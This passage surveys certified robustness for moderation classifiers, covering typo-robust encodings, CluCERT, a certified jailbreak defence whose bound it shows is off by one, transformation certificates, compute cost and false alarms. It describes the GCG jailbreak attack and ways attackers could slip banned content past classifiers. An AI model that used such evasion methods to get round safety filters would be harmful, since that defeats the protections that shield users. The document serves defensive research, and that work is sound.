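Typos are harder to undo than capitals because one misspelling can come from several words. "Aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt". In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) group words that are easily confused and replace each word with a code for its group before passing the text to a classifier.

Their attacker may make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two adjacent letters, but may not change the first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions.

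The simplest grouping links any two words that share a typo and gives each connected group a single code. This makes the codes very stable, meaning typos rarely change them, but it merges many unrelated words. The codes then have low fidelity, meaning they lose information the classifier needs.

A second version balances the two aims. It starts with each of the 100,000 most frequent words in its own group, and repeatedly merges the pair of groups that most improves a weighted score. The stability part of the score is the average number of codes that a word's typos can produce, where frequent words count for more. The fidelity part penalises merging frequent words. For two single words with frequencies a and b, the penalty works out at

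2ab/(a + b).

The penalty for merging two words that each make up 1% of all text is 0.01, while the penalty for merging one of them with a word that makes up 0.01% is only about 0.0002. A misspelling outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from.

To certify a sentence, the computer lists every code each word could turn into and runs the classifier on all combinations. If two words in a ten-word sentence have two possible codes and the rest have one, there are four versions to check. The attacker can alter each word independently, so every combination corresponds to a real misspelled text, and a failed check means a successful attack exists. Jones and colleagues did not check sentences with more than 10,000 versions, which made up 0.009% of the test examples, and counted them as failures.

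The table gives averages over six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. All systems use BERT as the classifier. The typo figures for the first two systems come from a limited attack, so their true accuracy under typos is at most the figure shown.

| System | Accuracy, unaltered text (%) | Accuracy under typos (%) | Texts with only one possible encoding (%) |
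|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | at most 6.6 | – |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2 | at most 35.3 | – |
| One code per connected group | 72.7 | 70.0, certified | 61.9 |
| Balanced groups | 76.1 | 71.3, certified | 45.9 |

The balanced version loses ten points of ordinary accuracy and fewer than five more under the worst typos. On film-review sentences it certified 80.7%, more than the interval-trained network of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues achieved on similar sentences, although that network had to withstand at most three character substitutions. Much of the advantage comes from being able to use BERT, which interval methods cannot usefully bound.

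Jones and colleagues also tested an attacker who may scramble the inner letters of every word. An encoding that represents each word by its first letter, sorted inner letters and last letter is exactly invariant to this attack, because shuffling the inner letters changes none of these. Certified accuracy therefore equals ordinary accuracy, at 81.4%, while plain BERT fell to 15.7% under attack. However, the encoding cannot distinguish words such as "martial" and "marital", which differ only in the order of their inner letters.

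The grouping would need changes for moderation. "Bitch" and "batch" share the typo "btch", so the version with connected groups gives them the same code. The balanced version can also hide rare slurs, because merging a rare word with a common one barely lowers the fidelity score, and the classifier then learns to treat the shared code as the common word. An operator could give banned terms extra weight in that score, but would lose some stability. The permitted typos also exclude common disguises such as "1diot", which changes the first letter, and "idi0t", which uses a digit.

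Few later papers seem to have built directly on this approach. Jones and colleagues suggested extending it to synonyms and to encodings that take context into account, but later work on certified text classifiers mostly turned to random deletion and Lipschitz bounds. There appears to be no published test of such encodings on moderated content.

### Characters, bytes, tokens or words

Certificates count edits in different units. Language models process text as subword tokens, which are usually whole common words and pieces of rarer ones. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "moderation" as one token but splits "moder@tion" into "moder", "@" and "tion". Changing one character then causes three token edits, a substitution and two insertions, so a certificate for two token edits does not cover it.

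The table converts a radius of R in each unit to a number of arbitrary character edits, rounded down. The byte figure is for UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, which uses one to four bytes per character.

| Unit of the certificate | Most units one character edit can affect | Character edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 1 | R |
| Byte | 4 | R/4 |
| Word | 2 | R/2 |
| Subword token | No fixed limit | No fixed number |

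A character edit affects two words only if it adds or removes a space, so a radius of R words covers at least R character edits if the attacker leaves the spaces unchanged. But a certificate for a few character edits may not cover replacing even one word.

The deletion method of Huang and colleagues can delete any unit of text, not only the model's tokens. At a deletion rate of 90%, its limit of six edits can therefore mean six characters or six words. Words are the better choice if the classifier still works on the remaining text. At this rate, a 38-word news item keeps about four whole words, or about 23 scattered letters if the system deletes characters instead.

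All of their experiments use whole words, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues use characters and a different kind of network. No published experiment seems to measure the certified accuracy of one classifier with several units of text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Huang and colleagues propose comparing different kinds of certificates by counting the texts they cover. On satirical and reliable news, with 95% of words removed, the median deletion certificate covers at least 10⁵⁴ texts and the median masking certificate about 10⁴⁷. But this count includes every meaningless string of words within the radius, so it favours units with a large vocabulary and is a poor guide to the edits that attackers would choose.

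### When the attacker can influence what the system keeps

Some methods remove part of a text and then certify what is left. The resulting certificate covers the upload only if the removal step is stable too. Let N(x) be the reduced text and T the set of altered reduced texts that the certificate covers. The guarantee carries over to the upload if

N(x') is in T for every x' in S(x).

Exact normalisation satisfies this condition because N(x') is always N(x). Robust Encodings satisfies it by listing every possible N(x') and checking each one.

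Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use a reducing step that depends on the whole text. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Ask a language model to rank the words by importance, and keep a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the shortened text. In each copy, keep a random selection of words and replace the others with synonyms.
3. Group the copies by meaning and discard all but the largest group.
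4. Have a language model classify the remaining copies, and take a majority vote.
5. Calculate a radius from the vote with a version of the masking formula.

With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the reported average certified radii are 1.58 words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on mathematical word problems. Masking with the same shortening step gives 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

These radii count changes to the shortened text, and a single change to the original can cause several of them. Suppose the first step reduces "The staff were kind and helpful" to "staff kind helpful". An attacker replaces "The" with "Rude", and the language model then keeps "Rude staff kind". All three positions have changed, so a certificate for two substitutions would not cover this single edit. An attacker could also replace filler words with striking but harmless ones until an insult ranks too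 low to be kept.

Using synonyms can also invalidate the proof, which requires the original and altered texts to produce the same copy whenever the words the attacker changed are among those replaced. They do if the replacements depend only on the words that remain. But if the system looks up synonyms of the replaced word, "awful" in the original may become "dreadful" while the attacker's "awesome" becomes "amazing", and the copies differ.

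The grouping step can make a close vote look unanimous. If 55% of the copies fall into one group, all flagged, and 45% into another, all allowed, the system discards the second group and records a vote of 100%. If an alteration then moves 6% of the copies from the first group to the second, the system keeps the second group and the vote drops to zero. Yet the formula would treat the original vote as safe against changes to nearly half of the copies.

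The appendix to the 2025 preprint of *CluCERT* also replaces a worst-case factor in the bound with an estimate, much as RanMASK does, so the reported radii are not proven even for the shortened text.

An operator could fix the first step by making the random changes before the ranking, so that the ranking counts as part of the base classifier. The language model would then have to rank the words in every copy instead of only once.

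A simpler repair is to remove only words on a fixed list, such as "the" and "of". One word edit to the upload then causes at most one word edit to the shortened text, so a random deletion certificate for the shortened text also applies to the upload with the same radius. A masking certificate does not carry over, because replacing "the" with an unlisted word makes the shortened text longer. Swapping one listed word for another now has no effect, but the radius for other edits does not increase. Random deletion leaves the same distribution of unlisted words whether or not the listed words are removed first, so a classifier that already ignores listed words produces the same votes.

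### Certified Semantic Smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to chatbot prompts. The method always keeps the structural tokens (the operator's instructions and the markers of the chat format), keeps a random selection of the user's tokens, and hides the rest from the model. A version of Llama 3 trained on such incomplete prompts processes up to 100,000 masked copies, and the majority result decides whether the system refuses the request.

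This split meets the stability condition as long as the operator's software fixes it in advance. If the software searched the whole prompt for format markers, a user could type a marker and the software would treat the user's words as structure.

The certificate fails for a different reason. Let ρ be the chance that a copy contains none of the r altered tokens. The masking argument requires the winning decision to lead the other by more than 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1.

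The difference changes the outcome at their preferred setting, which keeps 70% of the user's tokens, so a single altered token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complies whenever that token is present, a unanimous vote to refuse becomes a 70% vote to comply. The published formula would still certify the prompt against this change.

The next table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius the correct condition allows, even for a unanimous vote. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

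| User tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest provable radius | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9 |

Even the mistaken formula cannot produce all of these figures. With 70% of tokens kept and 100,000 unanimous copies, it returns at most 7, yet Cheng and colleagues report a median of 8 and, in another experiment, an average of 14.6.

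The method may still work well against known attacks. At the same setting, it cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. A corrected certificate would not explain the drop, because the proof covers only substitutions and GCG normally adds tokens to a prompt.

A lower threshold would recover a small guarantee but would, as usual, cause more false alarms. If the system refused whenever more than 10% of the copies led to a refusal, keeping 70% of the tokens in each copy could certify the refusal against one substituted token, provided that more than 80% of the copies of the original text led to a refusal.

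## How much protection does a certificate give a deployed moderation system?

A certificate protects a moderation system against small changes of a kind specified in advance. The certificates described so far don't cover most crops, overlays, paraphrases or translations. Researchers have certified some larger changes to images, such as rotation and blur, though those certificates often hold for far fewer images. Certifying every upload to a large platform could require more than a thousand graphics cards, and methods that need less computation weaken or remove the guarantee.

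### Everyday alterations are large

Re-encoding or shifting a picture can produce a large change when measured pixel by pixel, even though a viewer may hardly notice it. The table gives the L2 size of four illustrative changes to a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

| Alteration | L2 size |
|---|---|
| Three pixels turn from black to white | 3.0 |
| Re-encoding changes every colour value by two brightness levels | 3.0 |
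| The picture moves by one pixel, and neighbouring values differ by 0.05 | 19 |
| An overlay covers 5% of the picture and changes values there by 0.5 | 43 |

The best smoothed classifiers certify about 29% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 3.0. Mild re-encoding is therefore near the limit of what they can certify, and the other everyday changes are far beyond it. An L-infinity certificate is better suited to re-encoding. CertPHash reaches a radius of 8/255, which is enough if no value in the reduced image changes by more than eight brightness levels. An overlay changes some values by much more than that.

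Paraphrase and translation can replace nearly every word of a text, while random deletion at a rate of 90% certifies at most six replaced words. A larger radius would not solve this, because a certificate for 20 replaced words in a 20-word comment would have to cover every other 20-word text, including the harmless ones. Only a classifier that gives every 20-word text the same decision could satisfy it. Images have the same problem, since a set that contains every possible overlay includes overlays that hide the banned part. A useful certificate for such alterations would need a perturbation set based on what the content means rather than how much of it changes.

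### Does certification amount to security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

Their first objection is that a certificate doesn't show whether somebody has already altered an item. If an attacker gets a banned image past the classifier, the altered version may itself be certified. Zargarbashi and colleagues give a partial answer, which is to certify the item the system receives against every change that could lead back to the original. For pixel noise, these are changes of the same size. If the attacker may insert words, the certificate has to cover deletions. An attacker who stayed within the certified limit then cannot have changed the decision, but the operator cannot tell from an upload whether the attacker did so.

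Certificates may also help attackers find existing weaknesses faster, although they create no new ones. An attacker who knows the radius can skip every alteration within it, because none of them will succeed. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A moderation platform can easily do this, since users need only the decision. Keeping the radius secret helps less if attackers have a copy of the model and can calculate it themselves.

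Another complaint is that a radius means little without context. The certified region at an L2 radius of 2 may contain many other genuine images or none, and results on standard benchmarks may not carry over to a platform's own content. An operator could supply some of this context by measuring the distance between banned images in its records and their altered copies.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other defences. They consider the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but reply that the false sense of safety could outweigh it. They support this prediction about people's behaviour by analogy with privacy guarantees rather than with measurements of security teams. An operator that keeps its red team and human reviewers avoids most of this danger, and can judge a certificate by its coverage and drawbacks.

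The more serious objection for moderation is that a certificate covers only some kinds of attack. A certificate for changes that are small by one measure may not protect against changes that are small by another, and ordinary pixel certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. Researchers' main technical response has been to certify robustness to such transformations directly.

### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

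*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) limits the setting of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of the change to the pixels. Rotating a photograph by 10 degrees changes most of its pixels, but the attacker chooses only the angle.

For brightness, the system labels many copies of the image, each with a random brightness shift, and takes a vote. The attacker's shift and the random shift add up to a single shift, so the half-space argument applies to one number. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and 99% of the copies get the same label, the certified shift is 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.70, where 1 is the full range from black to white. This result doesn't depend on the number of pixels. However, the formula doesn't account for clipping, where software cuts off values beyond black and white when it saves a picture, so the proof does not strictly cover clipped images.

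Rotation is harder because each turn recalculates pixels by blending their neighbours, so two turns don't give exactly the same picture as one turn through the combined angle. The method therefore certifies a range of angles in four steps.

1. Choose many angles within the range and rotate the image to each of them.
2. Calculate an upper limit M on the L2 distance between any rotated version in the range and the nearest chosen one.
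3. Apply ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to each chosen version.
4. Certify the whole range if all the labels agree and every certified radius exceeds M.

Li, Weber and colleagues timed the method on CIFAR-10 with 556 angles. With up to 10,000 noisy copies of the image at each angle, one image could need 5.6 million model runs. The real number is usually far lower, because the method stops sampling as soon as a radius is known to exceed M. The method also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, which removes about 21% of a square image, so a moderation classifier that worked this way would miss a banned symbol in a corner.

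The table gives Li, Weber and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet photographs, in per cent. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search for the worst setting. The ordinary network was 74.4% accurate on unaltered photographs.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed system, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
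| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | Squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Translation | Up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The gains for brightness, contrast and blur are large, but for rotation the smoothed system withstood attacks about as often as the ordinary network, and for scaling it did 13 points worse. An operator who used it to guard against resized copies would have a proof but less robustness than with the ordinary network.

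Combining transformations lowers certified accuracy. It was 32.8% for a combination of blur with a squared radius of up to 10, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and 20% changes in contrast and brightness. Cropping an image and enlarging it to its original size combines a shift with a change of scale, a combination the main results do not include. The shift test also fills the empty edge with a mirror image of the picture, which a real crop does not do.

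*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certified 49% of ImageNet photographs against shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, compared with 28% for the 2021 method. It also certified 66% against gamma correction (a nonlinear change of brightness) with values from 1 to 2. For most transformations it estimates part of the bound numerically, so these certificates are less strict than a complete proof.

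*GSmooth* (2022) trains a neural network to imitate transformations that have no convenient formula, and reduces the certified radius to allow for the network's errors. On CIFAR-10, it certified 45.3% of images against pixelation, 44.6% against zoom blur and 25.0% against defocus, within the ranges tested.

Bound methods can certify rotations without random sampling. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (*Certified geometric robustness*, 2026) bound each pixel's value between two straight lines as the angle changes, then pass these bounds through the network. They split the range of angles into small intervals because the lines fit better over short ones. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 65% of images in 1.9 seconds each, while an earlier method took about 2,390 seconds to certify the same share. On TinyImageNet, they certified 18% against rotations of up to 5 degrees.

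Perspective changes, such as those from photographing a screen at an angle, are even harder to certify. For camera rotations of up to 5 degrees, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certified 10% of CIFAR-10 cases when the camera tilts up or down and 7% when it turns sideways. It certified no cases for networks that read traffic signs, although many of those checks timed out.

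### Changes described in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the position paper, comes closest to a perturbation set based on meaning. Its method works with models such as CLIP, which turn images and texts into vectors and give an image the label whose vector is most similar to the image's.

The user writes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method takes the part of the image's vector that lies in the plane of the two description vectors, and rotates it towards the second description. At angle φ, the lead of one label over another is

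A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are constants for that image and pair of labels. The method solves for the angles at which the lead is zero, so it finds exactly where the label changes. In one example, a picture of gyoza keeps its label for 77% of the way and then becomes a samosa.

The certificate covers one path through the vector space, but the vector of a real photograph of triangular gyoza may lie off that path. The method can allow for a deviation of up to δ, but the paper tests chosen values of δ and does not estimate how far real photographs deviate. Yang, Montague and colleagues also compared the paths with sequences of real photographs. For aircraft seen from different viewpoints, the share with an unchanged label differed between the two by an average of 26.8 percentage points. For several other datasets the difference was zero, which may only mean that the label never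 changed. An operator could use the method to find descriptions that confuse a classifier, but the method doesn't prove that altered uploads will stay flagged.

### Certifying 10 million images a day

If a platform receives 10 million images a day and certifies each with 10,000 noisy copies, it needs 100 billion model runs a day, or about 1.2 million per second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that smoothing one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 123.5 seconds on NVIDIA A100 graphics cards, using a standard vision transformer as the base classifier. If each card ran at that speed, the platform would need about 1,430 cards running continuously. A single card could run the unsmoothed model on all 10 million images in about three and a half hours.

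The platform can save most of this by taking the vote without calculating a radius. The next table uses the same speed and the abstention rates that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter measured on ImageNet.

| Copies per image | Model runs per day | Graphics cards | Abstentions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 billion | 14 | 1,200,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 143 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 billion | 1,430 | 100,000 |

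A two-stage system would need less compute than using 1,000 copies for every image. If the platform starts with 100 copies and reruns only the undecided images with 1,000, it needs 2.2 billion runs, or about 31 cards. It can still monitor its certified accuracy by certifying a random sample of labelled images. A sample of 10,000 images a day would occupy between one and two cards and give an estimate to within about one percentage point.

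If a system issues 10 million certificates a day, each with a failure probability of 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 10,000 a day. A wrong certificate gives a larger radius than the true vote share supports, though the decision may still be stable within that radius. Lowering the failure probability to one in a billion reduces the expected number to at most 0.01 a day and, with 10,000 copies, reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.2σ to 2.9σ.

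A low failure probability also matters for votes without a certified radius, because users can upload the same image repeatedly and the system draws new noise each time. If the failure probability is 0.001 per vote, the chance of at least one wrong decision in 1,000 attempts can be as high as 63%. Only images with a nearly even vote come close to this limit.

### Two attempts to cut the cost

The Laplace-bridged method, published in April 2026, calculates the vote from a linear approximation of the network. It takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph, about an eleventh of the time ordinary smoothing takes with 100,000 noisy copies. But ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies would take about 12.4 seconds, so the method would only reduce the number of cards the platform needs from 1,430 to 1,250. The method saves far more time on small devices that cannot process many copies at once. On a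 Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, it cut the time for one small image from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

The paper's algorithm returns a radius for each image, but its CIFAR-10 results showed that this radius is not a certificate for the smoothed network. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for each image, or even on average. The paper's confidence bound applies to samples from an approximating distribution, and the algorithm doesn't subtract the approximation error from the radius.

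The quick test that Zargarbashi and colleagues published in November 2026, which they call a proxy certificate, has a valid guarantee, but only on average over future inputs. They set its cut-off by running the full certificate on a few hundred images and ensuring that the test rarely approves noisy copies of those that fail. To allow for an attack of L2 size r, they lower the permitted error rate from α to

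Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

With a noise level of 0.5 and α = 5%, the permitted rate is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calibration rule adds one error as a precaution, so the quick test would need about 1,200 calibration images to approve anything at a radius of 0.75. The experiments used 200 to 500, which probably explains why this version has no ImageNet result at that radius. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for full smoothing.

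For the platform with 10 million images a day, 51 runs per image add up to 510 million runs a day, which would need about seven cards. The combined version, which falls back on the full certificate, needs 8.3 billion runs a day. At a radius of 0.14, the combined version approved 2.29 percentage points more images than full smoothing. That difference equals the reported error rate, so the additional approvals appear to be images that the full certificate rejected.

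The quick test loses more coverage on text. For news items with up to three inserted tokens, it covered 23.9%, compared with 61.8% for the full deletion certificate.

Zargarbashi and colleagues list high-throughput content pipelines among the possible uses of the quick test, where a limited error rate is tolerable. With α = 5%, the guarantee would allow an average of 500,000 wrong approvals among 10 million attacked images. They assume that attackers don't control the mix of unaltered content, but in moderation attackers decide what to upload. The quick test is safer for monitoring, or for choosing which images get a full certificate, than for the final decision on a banned image.

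### False alarms when violations are rare

A small loss of accuracy can produce many false alarms when almost all content is allowed. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million daily images break a rule. An ordinary classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 9,500 correct flags and 99,900 false alarms. If a smoothed version catches the same share but wrongly flags 3% of allowed images, false alarms rise to 299,700, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 8.7% to 3.1%.

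Even if attackers had altered all 10,000 banned images and smoothing caught every one, the platform would get about 20 additional false alarms for each image it caught. If the system also abstained on 1% of all images regardless of content, reviewers would have to check 100,000 images to find about 100 violations.

The loss can be smaller, as with the spam filter, where random deletion at a rate of 90% lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A platform would have to measure the change in false alarms on its own allowed content, because benchmark accuracy gives little information about a false-alarm rate near 1%.

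### From research to use

In 2025, Cullen and colleagues judged that research projects on certification had stayed at low levels of technology readiness. Their judgment covers the whole field, not only moderation. Companies can also support a claim of robustness in other ways, such as by reporting hours of red-teaming, as Anthropic does for its guardrail.

*Certified geometric robustness* has several co-authors at Airbus who want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method so far handles only classification, and they name object detection as the next step.

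Cullen and colleagues say that the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, both call for continuous monitoring and assessment of risk. They suggest that a small organisation might satisfy an audit by recording its certificates, while a larger one would have to decide how a certificate's radius should affect its other checks.

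They also call for shared, open software whose developers check both the code and the proofs, as the OpenDP project does for privacy tools. Privacy researchers found that rounding in computer arithmetic could break guarantees that were correct on paper. Smoothing software could have similar faults, since its proofs assume exact Gaussian noise.

A standard for moderation would have to specify the perturbation set, the test content and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, as well as a minimum radius. If it specified only the radius, a classifier that flags everything would meet any minimum for banned content that the sampling allows.
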